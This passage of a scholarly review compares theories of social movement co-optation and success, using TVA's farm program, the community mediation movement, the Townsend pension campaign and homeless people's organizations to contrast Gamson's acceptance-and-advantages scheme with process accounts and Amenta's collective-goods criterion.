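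One such dispute was over how much land TVA should buy around its reservoirs. At first it bought wide strips to protect the shoreline and open it to the public. The agricultural officials opposed public ownership of land that someone could farm, and they prevailed over the foresters and planners who wanted the strips. TVA bought much less land around later reservoirs. The board could legally have restored the old policy at its next meeting, so the change was not a binding constraint in the full sense. Reversing it would still have been politically difficult, because the Farm Bureau would have noticed and had allies in Congress.

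The agricultural officials also opposed two federal agencies that dealt with farmers without going through the colleges. The Farm Security Administration lent money to tenants and other poor farmers, and the Soil Conservation Service gave its own advice on erosion. Both were part of President Roosevelt's New Deal, as was TVA, but TVA's agricultural staff sided with the colleges and the Farm Bureau against them and so helped obstruct New Deal farm reform in the region.

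This affected who benefited from the fertilizer. The test program suited landowners who could afford to leave a field in pasture for several years, while tenants who might have to move after the harvest had little reason to improve someone else's soil. TVA worked with the white land-grant colleges and largely passed over the Black ones, which left Black farmers with even less influence over the program. Neither tenants nor Black farmers had anyone in the agency to represent them as the agricultural department represented the colleges.

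In return, TVA got political protection. The Farm Bureau and its allies in Congress supported the agency, including the power program that mattered most to Lilienthal, and he and the other directors left Harcourt Morgan largely free to run agriculture as he liked. The fate of another federal program suggests that losing the Farm Bureau's support was a real danger. *Democratic Planning in Agricultural Policy* (Gilbert 1996) describes how the Department of Agriculture expanded its planning bureau in late 1938. The Farm Bureau and other groups of wealthier farmers considered the planning program a threat to their control of farm policy, and by mid-1942 Congress had ended it by refusing to fund it. The comparison is loose, since TVA also had electricity customers who would have complained if it had closed, but a director who remembered that vote would still have been wary of offending the Farm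 Bureau.

Selznick may have made the arrangement sound too much like an organization adapting to its surroundings. Betz notes that many critics accused him of reifying the system, or treating an organization as a real thing with a character of its own. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of TVA's early years, puts more weight on New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". Arthur Morgan quarrelled publicly with TVA's other two directors until Roosevelt dismissed him in 1938. On this view, the farm interests gained influence partly because their allies won a struggle inside the agency, and TVA as a whole did not choose to co-opt anyone.

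That would change the explanation more than the findings. TVA still bought less land and opposed the other farm agencies, whether the agricultural officials were protecting the agency or simply beating their rivals. It is harder to show that the colleges caused these outcomes. Buying narrower strips also saved money, so a board under pressure to economize might have done it without prompting from the colleges. The dispute over the other farm agencies is better evidence of the colleges' influence, because TVA itself had much less to gain from it.

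### Community mediation and the courts

The farm interests Selznick studied were powerful before TVA approached them, and they influenced the agency. The community mediation movement, which Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen studied in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005), was far weaker than the court system it wanted to change, and the courts influenced the movement more than it influenced them.

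In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides of a dispute reach an agreement but has no power to impose one. The American movement that Coy and Hedeen describe arose in the late 1970s, when its advocates considered the justice system expensive, slow and unresponsive to individuals and communities. They also valued community training, social justice, volunteering, empowerment and local control over how people settle disputes. Coy and Hedeen argue that over the next quarter century, mediation became increasingly institutionalized and underwent "various degrees of co-optation" in its dealings with the courts.

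They divide this process into four stages, each with several steps. The first runs from the start of the movement to its early engagement with the authorities. In the second, the authorities appropriate the movement's language and methods. In the third, the authorities assimilate its people and programs, whose goals change as a result. In the fourth, they regulate what the movement built, while its members decide how to respond. The wider history of American mediation offers examples of each stage.

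In the first stage, activists and many judges could both support neighborhood centers where volunteers mediated quarrels between neighbors. Activists thought that courts served poor neighborhoods badly, and the judges thought that minor disputes took up too much of their time. In 1978 the federal Justice Department funded three experimental Neighborhood Justice Centers, in Atlanta, Kansas City and Los Angeles. The Atlanta center, which worked closely with the courts, received many more cases than the Los Angeles center, which relied more on people coming in from the neighborhood. A funder who compared the centers by caseload would have concluded that they needed the courts. San Francisco's Community Boards, which began in the same period, chose to stay apart from the courts and find disputes through neighborhood outreach.

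In the second stage, courts took up the idea and adapted it to their own purposes. From 1981, for example, California required parents who disagreed over custody to try mediation before a judge would hear the dispute. As in community mediation, a third person helped the parents reach an agreement, but taking part was compulsory and the mediators were generally professionals who worked for or with the court. Most people would reasonably have called both this and a volunteer session in a church hall "mediation", which made it harder for activists to explain what they wanted that the courts weren't already providing.

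New York provides an example of the third stage. A 1981 law created a program of state grants for community dispute resolution centers and put the court system in charge of it. The program gave the centers steadier funding and let people who had started as volunteers make a career of the work. It also required the centers to report to the courts on the cases they handled. A director with one free afternoon a week would naturally spend it on the referrals that justified next year's grant rather than on teaching tenants to run their own meetings, even if nobody told her to drop the training.

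In the fourth stage, regulation helped determine who could mediate. New York required mediators in its funded centers to have at least 25 hours of training, which a committed volunteer could manage. When Florida began certifying court mediators in the late 1980s, it initially reserved the larger civil cases for experienced lawyers and former judges. This may have reassured the parties, but it excluded the respected neighbors whom the movement had imagined as mediators. By the mid-1980s some activists were warning that professionalization, bureaucratization and legalization threatened community-based mediation, and in the 1990s centers formed a national association that promoted volunteer mediators and community governance.

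The community mediation movement gained money, a regular supply of cases and official recognition, and many people settled disputes without paying a lawyer. In return, it gave up much of its control over which disputes it handled and how success was measured. It also risked losing its ambition to change the conditions that cause disputes. Suppose ten tenants of the same landlord complain about broken heating, and the court refers each complaint to mediation separately. The mediators may get all ten apartments repaired, and each session will look like a success. But the tenants may never meet, and the landlord can go on neglecting his other buildings.

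The four stages are harder to accept as a general pattern for two reasons. First, some early mediation programs were official from the start, such as one that the city prosecutor's office in Columbus, Ohio, began in 1971, so the authorities there did not need to appropriate the method from activists. Second, Coy and Hedeen built their model from a single movement that they judged to have been co-opted, so it cannot show how often groups that reach the second stage go on to the fourth. They claim about as much as one case can support, suggesting only that scholars of other movements may find the model useful "in whole or in part".

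### What a process account detects, and what it loses

Someone who knew only how the mediation movement ended up could easily miss that its goals had changed. A center that once hoped to give a neighborhood control over its own disputes might now aim to settle 80% of the cases a court sends it, and by that standard it succeeds if it settles 85%. Gamson's coder would need the original list of demands to notice the change, whereas someone studying co-optation as a process would treat a change in goals as one of the main things to look for.

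A change in language is another early sign of co-optation, because people often change how they describe their work before they change the work. A researcher could read a mediation center's annual reports in order and note when "parties" replaced "neighbors" or when settlement rates replaced stories about residents. This is weak evidence on its own, since activists who write for a judge will use a judge's vocabulary whatever they believe. It is stronger if the same words start to appear in the reports activists write for each other.

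Funding is easier to measure. Suppose a center gets 20% of its income from the courts in one year and 75% ten years later, while the number of people it helps stays the same. Its place in Gamson's grid hasn't changed, but a judge who dislikes its methods can now close it. This dependence can affect the center's behavior even if the courts never make a threat, because the director knows what they could do. A funder can also depend on the groups it funds. TVA paid the salaries of college staff, yet the colleges influenced TVA more than it influenced them, because it needed support from their allies that it couldn't buy.

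A group can therefore use a process account to recognize co-optation while it still has time to change course, which it cannot do with a code for the final outcome. But Coy and Hedeen write of degrees and dimensions of co-optation, and it is difficult to say which degree justifies calling a movement co-opted. A center might receive most of its money from the courts but still train tenants and sometimes refuse a referral. Two researchers who agreed on these facts might still disagree about the center's stage, one placing it in the third because of the money and the other in the second because of the refusals. Gamson's coders, by contrast, could at least ask whether the tenants had received anything new.

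Process accounts also tend to rely more on participants' memories, which often contain blame. *The Inner Struggle* (2025), an article on authenticity in social movements, treats moral concepts and attributions of responsibility as inherent to how activists experience co-optation. A founder who left when her center signed a court contract may describe the contract as the moment the center abandoned its purpose, so a researcher also needs to check the minutes and financial records to see what the center stopped doing.

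### Holdo on inclusion without co-optation

Many writers on protest assume that an elite invites its critics in to neutralize them. The political scientist Markus Holdo disputes this assumption in several works, including *Cooptation and non-cooptation* (2019). In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson define co-opting as using apparently cooperative practices to absorb contenders without giving them any new advantages. The contenders can then no longer appear credible and independent, so they lose legitimacy and become politically irrelevant.

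This definition combines Gamson's outcome with a process. Holdo concludes from it that if absorbing critics destroys their credibility, their support is no longer much use to the people who absorbed them. Suppose the director of the transit authority needs voters to approve a new bus tax. An endorsement from the riders' association will help him only if voters believe that its president would have opposed the tax if she thought it was a bad deal. He therefore has a selfish reason to let her keep criticizing him, and perhaps to restore a night route to win her support.

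Holdo, in *Power Games*, assumes for the sake of argument that elites always act to keep their power and shows that co-optation may still often be the wrong strategy for them. He divides their dealings with movements into three phases: preparation, setting the terms, and confrontation. In each phase, elites choose between co-optation and conditional cooperation depending on whether they expect legitimacy to help them reach their goals. Because cooperation generates legitimacy, a movement can also use it strategically. In the bus example, the president could make her support for the tax conditional on the night route.

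By Holdo's definition, TVA did not co-opt the Farm Bureau and the colleges, because they kept their independence and received real advantages from the agency. Selznick, however, made them his main example of informal co-optation. Holdo's explanation fits the case less well than his definition does. TVA's directors wanted the Farm Bureau's support largely because the Bureau could hurt them in Congress, and they would have wanted it even if it had added nothing to the agency's reputation. A group without such power would have to rely much more on its own reputation.

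The county fertilizer associations are harder for Holdo's argument to explain. They had little independence to lose, since TVA and the county agents had helped to create them, and they had little say over policy. Yet they made the agency look democratic. Lilienthal praised its partnership with local people in a popular 1944 book, and Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* criticizes him for portraying TVA's "self-serving compromises as visionary ideals". Readers in New York or London could not know how little a county committee decided. Formal co-optation can evidently produce legitimacy when the audience is too far away to see how it works, so Holdo's argument is strongest where outsiders can check whether the critics are still independent.

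Community mediation gives Holdo's theory mixed support. In the late 1970s, courts faced complaints about cost and delay, and a center that neighbors trusted could help answer them. Once courts had their own mediation programs, they needed an independent partner less, so Holdo would expect them to cooperate less and control more. The history broadly fits this prediction. But cost could explain it equally well, because a court that wants to clear its calendar has reasons to standardize mediation whether or not it worries about its reputation. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare courts that were under public criticism with similar courts that were not, and see whether the criticized courts gave their centers more freedom.

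### Coding the two cases by Gamson's scheme

Neither of the groups that Selznick considered co-opted was a challenger in Gamson's sense. Farm policy makers already consulted the colleges and the Farm Bureau routinely, and the county associations were largely products of the program they helped to run. Strictly, a coder should leave both groups out, but coding them is useful because it shows how much the two definitions differ.

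| Group | Accepted? | New advantages? | Result by Gamson's scheme | Verdict of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges and Farm Bureau, with TVA as antagonist | Yes, through agreements and posts | Yes, in money and policy | Full response, if they count as challengers | Informal co-optation (Selznick) |
| County fertilizer associations, with TVA as antagonist | Partly, through consultation | Fertilizer, but little sign of an earlier demand for it | No sound code | Formal co-optation (Selznick) |
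| Mediation movement, loose reading of gains | Yes, through recognition and referrals | Yes, in access to mediation | Full response | Various degrees of co-optation (Coy and Hedeen) |
| Mediation movement, strict reading of gains | Yes, through recognition and referrals | No, because it missed its wider aims | Co-optation | Various degrees of co-optation (Coy and Hedeen) |

The disagreement over the Farm Bureau is the most striking. Selznick called the arrangement co-optation because he was studying its effect on TVA, whose own reforms suffered. One could try to reach his conclusion by treating TVA's conservationists and planners as the challenger and the valley's farm establishment as the antagonist. The establishment accepted TVA as a partner, while tenants and poor farmers gained little from its farm program, so the result would be co-optation. But a federal agency that can take people's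 land is a strange challenger, and the millions who got cheap electricity from it would complicate coding the outcome as co-optation.

The scheme also leaves out tenants and Black farmers unless they had an organization that challenged TVA. A coder could record a full response for the Farm Bureau without noticing that the same policy had left other people worse off. Selznick noticed because he followed TVA's decisions rather than what happened to one group.

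Whether the mediation movement was co-opted depends mainly on which of its aims a coder counts. A woman who settles a dispute with her landlord in two weeks, without paying for a lawyer, has received something the movement sought for her. On the loose reading, that is a new advantage, and the movement achieved a full response. The strict reading is harder to apply because the movement did fairly well on cost, speed and the use of volunteers but worse on local control and social justice, and there is no obvious way to weigh these aims against each other. I would code the movement as co-opted on that reading, because it set out to offer an alternative to the courts and many of its centers came to depend on them.

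A single code for the whole country still hides the differences that interested Coy and Hedeen. Coding each center separately would preserve them, but it would give an odd result for centers that kept their distance from the courts, such as San Francisco's Community Boards. If the courts never accepted such a center but residents received mediation, Gamson's definitions would classify it as preemption, even though the challenger itself provided the new service and the courts had conceded nothing.

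## The Townsend Plan and gains that a failed program can bring

Whether the mediation movement was co-opted depends on which of its many aims a coder counts. The American pension movement of the 1930s had one famous aim, a government pension of $200 a month for everyone over sixty, which it never achieved. But while the movement campaigned, Congress created the country's first general programs of federal support for old people and then made them more generous. Since the early 1990s, the sociologist Edwin Amenta has studied how much the movement contributed to these changes.

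### A demand that Congress never met

Francis Townsend was a doctor in Long Beach, California, who lost his job with the city's health department in 1933, at age 66. He wrote eight letters about pensions to a local newspaper and within five months, according to History News Network, had started a social movement. By the end of 1934 his supporters had formed about 1,000 clubs, mostly in California and the West, as Brownlee notes in a review of Amenta's book on the movement. Amenta and Michael Young, in a chapter of Giugni, McAdam and Tilly (1999), *How Social Movements Matter*, put the movement's peak at about one million members in 1936, while the publisher of Amenta's *When Movements Matter* (2006) gives two million.

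Under the Townsend Plan, pensioners would have had to stop working and spend each monthly payment within the month. A 2% tax on every transaction, including sales between businesses, would have funded the pensions. Mitchell (2001), in *Townsend and Roosevelt*, shows how large the demand was. Each pensioner would have received $2,400 a year, when the country produced about $570 per person in 1935. If everyone over sixty had taken the money, the pensions would have cost about 40% of national output.

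President Roosevelt offered much less. The Social Security Act of 1935 set up two programs for the old. Old-Age Assistance gave federal grants to states that paid pensions to old people in need. Old-Age Insurance, which Americans now call Social Security, tied pensions to past wages and was not due to start paying until 1942. *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act* explains that assistance remained the larger program until the 1950s. Every state had an assistance program by 1939, and Congress amended the act in favor of the aged in 1939 and 1950. By then the Townsend clubs were in decline.

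Roosevelt never agreed to meet Townsend and regarded him, in Mitchell's words, as "a dangerous crackpot". In 1936 his administration encouraged a House investigation designed to discredit the movement. Townsend walked out of the hearings, and a court convicted him of contempt of Congress. He refused to ask for a pardon, but Roosevelt gave him one in 1938.

The Townsend movement could go in any of Gamson's four cells, even if coders agreed on the facts. It gained no new advantages on a strict reading of its stated goal, but a loose reading would count the pensions of some kind that old people did gain. Whether it won acceptance depends partly on which antagonist the coder chooses. Roosevelt never accepted Townsend as anyone's spokesman, so if he is the antagonist, the outcome is collapse on the strict reading and preemption on the loose one. Congressional committees, however, heard Townsend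 testify, and John McGroarty, who won a California seat in the House on a Townsend platform in 1934, drafted the movement's bills. A coder who treated Congress as the antagonist and counted this as acceptance would record co-optation on the strict reading and full response on the loose one.

### The collective-goods criterion

Amenta and Young propose judging a challenger by the collective goods it wins for the people it claims to represent. A collective good is a benefit that members of a group cannot easily be excluded from, whether or not they helped win it. An Old-Age Assistance payment counts as a collective good even though it went only to people in need, because a poor widow who had never heard of Townsend could get it as easily as the president of her local club. The roughly $75,000 that Townsend's business partner, Robert Clements, made from the movement does not count as a collective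 good.

Gamson's new advantages also have to reach the beneficiary, but the challenger must have sought them. Amenta and Young would count benefits that the challenger never asked for or even opposed. The Townsend clubs campaigned against Roosevelt's bill, and a contemporary account that Mitchell quotes describes millions of people in the West ridiculing an offer of $30 a month. If the clubs nonetheless pushed Congress into passing the bill, Amenta and Young would rank them among the most influential challengers in American history.

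The criterion also excludes parts of a program that don't help its beneficiaries. The Townsend Plan required pensioners to stop working, and Amenta and Young suggest treating that requirement as a disadvantage to old people. A coder who gave the movement a point for each clause that became law would count the requirement as a success if it passed.

Conversely, they warn that a challenger can achieve everything it asked for and still have little impact, because it asked for little. The Townsend movement wanted the California legislature to petition Congress in favor of the plan, and the legislature did, but the petition didn't increase anyone's pension. A riders' association that asked only for a printed night timetable would be in the same position if it got the timetable but there were still no night buses.

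A challenger can also leave its beneficiary worse off, which Gamson's scheme cannot record because its lowest score is for gaining nothing. In California's 1934 election for governor, the Democrat Upton Sinclair proposed pensions of $50 a month but would not endorse the Townsend Plan. The Republican governor, Frank Merriam, endorsed it, and the movement opposed Sinclair. Merriam could endorse the plan without having to enact it, since only Congress could create a national pension. After he won, he backed the petition and recommended no change in the state's own old-age payments. Mitchell thinks the alliance may have provided Merriam's margin of victory. If it did, and if Sinclair could have got his pensions through the legislature, the movement cost old Californians money.

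The new criterion requires the researcher to make more decisions, including who the beneficiary is. Townsend claimed that his plan would help everyone by ending the Depression, but Amenta and Young choose the aged, who provided most of his support and would have received the pensions. This choice is reasonable, though it leaves out the younger workers who would have paid through higher prices. An economist who testified on the plan in 1935 thought that the tax could raise prices by 24%.

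Researchers also have to decide what counts as a benefit. Amenta and Young want them to consider both what people say they want and what would actually help them. In a 1939 poll that Mitchell reproduces, 46% of people over sixty favored the Townsend Plan and 46% opposed it, so even the group's own opinion doesn't settle the matter. A researcher who can choose the benefits after seeing what happened will almost always find one. Gamson's strict reading prevents this, because the challenger wrote its program before anyone knew the outcome. A researcher who uses collective goods can get similar protection by choosing a measure in advance, such as the average monthly payment to people over sixty-five, and keeping it even if the result is disappointing.

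### From one-time payments to lasting leverage

Amenta and Young rank collective goods by how long they last and what they make possible. The lowest level is a single decision with no consequences for later benefits. In 1936, for example, American veterans of the First World War won early payment of a bonus that the government had promised them for 1945. The payment went to everyone who qualified, including those who had not campaigned for it, but it gave them no claim to further payments and did nothing for veterans of later wars. Official use of a more respectful name, such as "senior citizens", belongs at the same level.

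Most challengers aim for the middle level, a policy that provides benefits until someone ends it. Old-Age Assistance was such a policy. Once a state had a pension law, an office to run it and a list of people entitled to payments, a legislator who wanted to end the pensions had to propose taking money away from old people. Beneficiaries of such a policy no longer have to win the argument for it again every year.

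The highest level is continuing leverage over decisions. A group can gain it by winning the vote, and a union by winning a legal right to bargain. The Townsend movement won no such leverage nationally, but most old people could already vote, so they needed it less than many groups did. Pension campaigners in Colorado came closer when they amended the state constitution. The amendment made pensions harder for the legislature to cut, although raising payments took a lot of litigation.

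The same three levels apply to companies. Workers might win back pay for a strike, a contract that raises wages every year, or a say in how the company invests. Amenta and Young count each of these as a collective good only if workers in general receive it, so a union president's access to the chief executive does not count.

The levels measure how long a gain lasts, not how large it is. An extra $5 a month takes five years to add up to a one-time payment of $300, so a woman of eighty may get more from the single payment. A policy can also belong to the middle level and still be worth little if the payments are tiny or few people can qualify. It therefore makes sense to record the amount and the number of recipients as well as the level.

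### Tests across states and over time

None of this establishes that the Townsend movement caused the gains. Amenta and Young complain that Gamson credited a group with new advantages if its program was mostly in force within fifteen years of the group's end, regardless of who brought that about. The Depression makes the movement's effect hard to isolate because it ruined many old people, which gave Townsend an audience and also gave Congress a reason to help them.

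Researchers can look for the Townsend movement's effect by comparing states, because the Social Security Act let each state decide how much to pay and the movement was much stronger in some states than in others. If the movement made a difference, states where it was strong should have paid more than otherwise similar states where it was weak.

Similar states are hard to find. By the early 1950s, California and Colorado paid the highest Old-Age Assistance in the country, and both had active pension movements. But California had made its counties provide for the elderly poor in 1929, four years before Townsend's first letter. Many Americans also retired there, and about a third of its electorate was over fifty at the movement's peak. These older voters could have produced both the clubs and the generous pensions. Anyone who simply compared California with a younger state would credit the clubs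 with the whole difference in pensions.

Amenta and his colleagues addressed this by breaking the movement's influence into smaller steps. He, Bruce Carruthers and Yvonne Zylan first examined the movement in a 1992 article. Amenta and colleagues summarize the article as finding that congressional candidates the movement endorsed were more likely to win where it had mobilized more people. This is evidence only about elections, which matter only if the winners behave differently from the people they defeat.

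*Age for Leisure?* (Amenta, Caren and Olasky 2005) tested that second step using state data on Old-Age Assistance from the 1930s and 1940s and a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions for senior citizens. Spending on old-age programs was significantly higher where legislators endorsed by the movement were in office, and senators' votes depended partly on the movement's electoral activity. The study also controlled for public opinion, because if people in a state already liked pensions, they would both join Townsend clubs and elect generous legislators, and the clubs would look influential even if they had achieved nothing.

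Together the two studies suggest a plausible route from clubs to votes to payments, but endorsements are a troublesome measure. A movement may endorse candidates who are going to win anyway in order to look powerful, or candidates who already agree with it in order to get results. In either case, some of the endorsement's apparent effect is due to the candidate. The error can also go the other way, because an endorsed politician may do nothing, as the Merriam episode shows. Controls for public opinion and other conditions reduce these problems, but they can't establish what would have happened if the movement had backed someone else.

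Amenta and his colleagues were also testing a wider theory, political mediation. Under this theory, the effect of a movement's strength and tactics depends on the political setting and on what the movement wants. For instance, a large membership might be enough to persuade a friendly legislature, while in a hostile one the movement might have to threaten legislators' seats. A researcher who averaged the two cases would wrongly conclude that membership has a modest effect everywhere. To test claims of this kind, Amenta and Young recommend qualitative comparative analysis. The researcher records for each state whether the movement was strong, whether the politics were favorable and whether pensions were generous, then looks for combinations of conditions that regularly go with generous pensions.

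Changes over time offer simpler support for the theory. Amenta found in his 2006 book that the movement's message stayed much the same while its influence rose and fell considerably, so the message alone cannot explain the varying results. The book concludes that the movement failed to get its own plan enacted but supplied the political impetus behind old-age policy in its formative years. *Social Movements and “Social Security”* (2022) returns to six episodes in which Amenta considers the movement to have had broad influence on legislation. In some of these episodes, but not all, the movement also changed the ideas behind the policy, such as how a law described the people it covered and justified paying them. Sometimes its efforts backfired. Congress could evidently raise old people's pensions without adopting the movement's view of why they deserved them.

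### Four stages at which a movement can matter

Domhoff gives Townsend little credit for the 1935 act. In *How Corporate Moderates Created the Social Security Act*, he argues that the principles of Old-Age Insurance came from company pension plans, and that experts supported by moderate business leaders and foundations worked out the details. Much of his apparent disagreement with Amenta arises because the two are describing different parts of lawmaking.

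Amenta and Young divided lawmaking into setting the agenda, writing the content and passing the bill. Amenta and colleagues later added implementation as a fourth stage. A movement may influence one stage and not the others, and the outcome of each stage has its own rival explanations.

| Stage | What influence would look like | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Leaders take up pensions because of the campaign | The Depression had already made old-age poverty a public issue |
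| Content | The bill pays more, or sooner, than its drafters had planned | Officials changed their minds for other reasons |
| Passage | Legislators vote for a bill they would otherwise have opposed | Their party or their voters wanted it |
| Implementation | Agencies pay more of the people who qualify, or pay them more | The state has more money to spend |

The movement's claim is weakest at the agenda stage. The Wilson Center recounts that two members of Congress introduced a bill in 1932 to pay a third of the cost of state pensions, and that the House had passed it by 1934. The Democratic platform of 1932 also called for old-age insurance under state laws. Townsend had not published anything about pensions by then. His campaign may have kept attention on the issue or made it more urgent, but Congress was already considering it.

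Domhoff's argument is mainly about content. The Townsend clubs certainly did not design Old-Age Insurance, and he may well be right that it was modeled on corporate pensions. But he deliberately gives less attention to Old-Age Assistance, the program that Amenta's state comparisons measure. The movement more plausibly influenced the content of the 1939 amendments, which brought the first monthly insurance pensions forward from 1942 to 1940 and moved the program away from the large reserve fund Roosevelt had wanted. Mitchell holds that pressure from Townsend's supporters kept affecting the program after 1935, and he points to these changes in particular. The timing alone does not show how much the pressure contributed.

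The size of Townsend's demand may have helped Roosevelt pass Social Security. Mitchell argues that many conservatives in Congress could not vote against both the Townsend Plan and Social Security without appearing hostile to old people, so they chose the cheaper of the two. If Mitchell is right, the movement helped pass a law it opposed. Direct evidence would be a letter or diary in which a conservative gave this reason for his vote. The 1939 Senate vote is easier to study because researchers can compare senators who faced different degrees of electoral pressure.

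The states largely controlled implementation. Colorado's constitutional amendment and the later increases in California affected what people received, and a researcher who stopped at the passage of the federal act would miss these effects. Challengers had the most difficulty influencing implementation where political rights were most restricted, as in much of the South.

Amenta and Young treat influence at any stage as raising the expected value of the benefits. In a made-up example, a pension bill has a 50% chance of coming to a vote, a 40% chance of passing if it does, and would pay $20 a month. Its expected value to an old person is 0.5 × 0.4 × $20, or $4 a month. A movement that raises the chance of a vote to 75% increases this to $6. If the movement instead gets the pension doubled to $40, but the cost scares off so many legislators that the chance of passage falls to 15%, the expected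 value drops to $3. If poor implementation keeps half of those who qualify from claiming the pension, each of these figures falls by half.

Something like the second result seems to have happened to Townsend. The promise of $200 a month drew members to the clubs, but Amenta found that opponents used that promise to reduce public support for the movement's own bills, which offered much less. The organization was also better at recruiting than lobbying. Despite its huge membership, it could not present coherent testimony to Congress.

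Amenta and Young call influence at a single stage a beneficial impact even if no law follows. This is generous, because a better chance of a pension is worth having, but if the bill dies the beneficiary has received nothing. A historian may fairly credit a movement with getting a bill to a vote, but a coder recording new advantages should wait until the payments are made.

### Whether acceptance still deserves a place

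The collective-goods criterion leaves out acceptance. Amenta and Young argue that acceptance in itself helps nobody and may lead a challenger's leaders to sell out the people they represent. Amenta and colleagues give a more practical reason, which is that democratic states now recognize most challengers. Suppose that 95 of 100 groups win acceptance and 60 gain nothing new. At least 55 of those 60 would then be co-opted in Gamson's sense, however differently their antagonists treated them. We would learn little more from the label than that a group had failed, because officials recognize almost every group.

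Amenta and colleagues keep a modified form of inclusion because a position in government can lead to collective benefits. McGroarty could introduce a bill, and an official who runs a pension program can decide how readily it pays. Inclusion is still a possible means to collective benefits rather than a gain in itself.

Two episodes from California show why it helps to consider a group's official positions separately from the benefits its constituents receive. Earl Warren became governor in 1942 after promising to do something for the state's pension campaigners. He then appointed their representatives to an advisory commission and raised Old-Age Assistance. The appointments did not necessarily lead to the increase, because Warren had reason to provide both to win the same votes. In 1948, pension campaigners won a referendum that raised payments again and put an associate of their leader,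 George McLain, in charge of the department that ran the program. A second referendum a year later removed the provisions that had given them control but left the higher payments in place.

Acceptance is still worth recording, partly because democracies don't recognize every group. Roosevelt refused for years to meet the leader of one of the largest movements in the country, and he would not send a representative to its 1940 convention. Consultation may be too common to be of much use as evidence, but negotiation and inclusion are rarer and therefore more informative.

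Acceptance can also be hard to separate from the highest level of gain. Amenta and Young count a right to collective bargaining as a collective good if all the workers in an industry have a democratic part in the decisions. But employers often grant such rights by recognizing a union, which Gamson would count as acceptance. Amenta and Young can fairly reply that the gain is the employer's obligation to bargain, which a union hasn't won if its officers only meet informally with the owner. That is a good rule for deciding which kinds of acceptance are also gains, but it implies that some kinds are.

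The best reason to keep acceptance is that researchers cannot study co-optation without it. A group that spends ten years on an advisory board and gains nothing gets the same score for collective goods as a group that spends ten years without a seat and gains nothing. Yet the first group may have given up protests, lawsuits or election campaigns to keep its seat, and its members would want to know whether that was a bad bargain. Amenta and Young point to a solution in Charles Ragin's later reanalysis of Gamson's data, which treated access as a condition that might lead to new advantages or prevent them. Acceptance then no longer counts as a success, but researchers still have to record it to find out whether it helps.

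## Homeless and toxic-waste groups and whether a seat leads to gains

If access can either lead to new advantages or prevent them, as Ragin's reanalysis allows, a challenger needs to know which is more likely before it accepts a seat on an official committee. Researchers can answer that only if they record seats and gains separately and keep tracking groups after they are admitted, and few have done both. The most useful evidence comes from homeless people's organizations in American cities and from a comparison of the nuclear freeze campaign with the movement against toxic waste.

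### Scales that start with access

In 1975 the political scientist Paul Schumaker proposed five levels of government response to a protest group, beginning with a willingness to listen. In a chapter of *The Politics of Social Protest* (Jenkins and Klandermans 1995), Paul Burstein, Rachel Einwohner and Jocelyn Hollander adopted his levels and added a sixth, for changes to the political system. The levels might apply as follows to a group that wants its city to open a shelter.

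| Level of response | What the city does |
|---|---|
| Access | A council committee hears the group's concerns |
| Agenda | A councillor introduces a bill to fund the shelter |
| Policy | The council passes the bill |
| Output | The city opens and staffs the shelter |
| Impact | Fewer people sleep outside |
| Structural | The city changes its rules so that homeless people help choose its housing board |

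Most of these levels fall within the stages of lawmaking that Amenta and his colleagues use, but impact goes beyond them. For example, a city can open a shelter exactly as the law requires, but nobody may sleep there because it is too far from where people find work.

Schumaker's "access" requires less of a government than Gamson's "acceptance", although Burstein and colleagues call the two similar. Their examples of access are testifying at a congressional hearing and submitting a brief in someone else's lawsuit. A committee can listen to a witness without agreeing that she speaks for a group, so many groups with access would not count as accepted.

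Burstein and colleagues also think that a group has to gain access before it can win a change in policy. This is often true, but preemption is by definition an exception. The American rioters of the 1960s had no seat on any decision-making body, yet one study that Burstein and colleagues review found that welfare payments rose with the number of riots, regardless of how severe the riots were.

There is some evidence that different things help a group to win access and to change policy, so access may not simply be a smaller amount of the same success. Burstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Carol Mueller, who found that violent protest won symbolic reassurances more often than actual change. They also note that in Gamson's data a group's size helped it to gain acceptance but had little effect on whether it won new advantages. A large membership may make a group hard to ignore without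 giving officials a particular reason to do what it asks.

Such differences are easy to miss because most groups that win a policy also have access. Suppose that 40 groups, most of them well organized, gain access, and 30 of the 40 go on to win a policy. Good organization might have helped them gain access, helped them once they had it, or both. To find out, a researcher would have to compare groups with and without access, and then separately compare the 30 groups that won a policy with the ten that had access and won nothing. Groups like those ten matter most for studying co-optation, and there are usually very few of them.

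Other scholars distinguish taking part from getting results without putting them in order. Herbert Kitschelt's 1986 comparison of the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany separated procedural gains (new ways to take part in decisions) from substantive gains (changes in policy). Claus Offe, as Suh explains his terms, also distinguished procedural success, in which a movement takes part in making policy, from political success, in which parties or state institutions recognize it as representing a collective interest. Gamson's term "acceptance" covers both. If a ministry let a group's engineers join a working party purely as technical experts, the group would have procedural success alone. It would have political success alone if a prime minister praised it as the voice of the unemployed but never invited it to take part in making policy.

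Kitschelt also gave a reason why officials might give critics seats without intending to change policy. In his view, when a government is closed and inflexible, people who began by opposing one policy may start to question the government's legitimacy. Letting critics take part reduces that risk, whether or not they win the changes they want.

According to Burstein and colleagues, scholars know little about what happens after a group gains access, partly because of how they define movements. Gamson and Charles Tilly both treated being an outsider as essential, so once a group has regular access it becomes a lobby, and movement scholars lose interest in it. Burstein and colleagues prefer to count as a movement any organized effort at social change that uses disruptive, unofficial tactics at least some of the time. Under that definition, a group that sits on a committee is still a movement if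 it also blocks roads.

### Four outcomes for 15 homeless organizations

Daniel Cress and David Snow did fieldwork on 15 organizations of homeless people in eight American cities, including Philadelphia, Detroit and Tucson. In a 2000 article, they judged each organization on four outcomes. Representation meant places on boards or task forces that dealt with homelessness. Resources meant things the organization itself could use, such as money or an office. Rights meant protections for homeless people, for example against police harassment, and relief meant services such as shelter and housing.

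Gamson's scheme describes these outcomes better than a single score for success would. Representation is a form of acceptance, usually inclusion, while rights and relief are new advantages because they reach people who never joined. Resources are harder to classify. Office space from the city might be evidence that it accepts the organization, or a way to make the organization dependent on the city, but it is not a new advantage.

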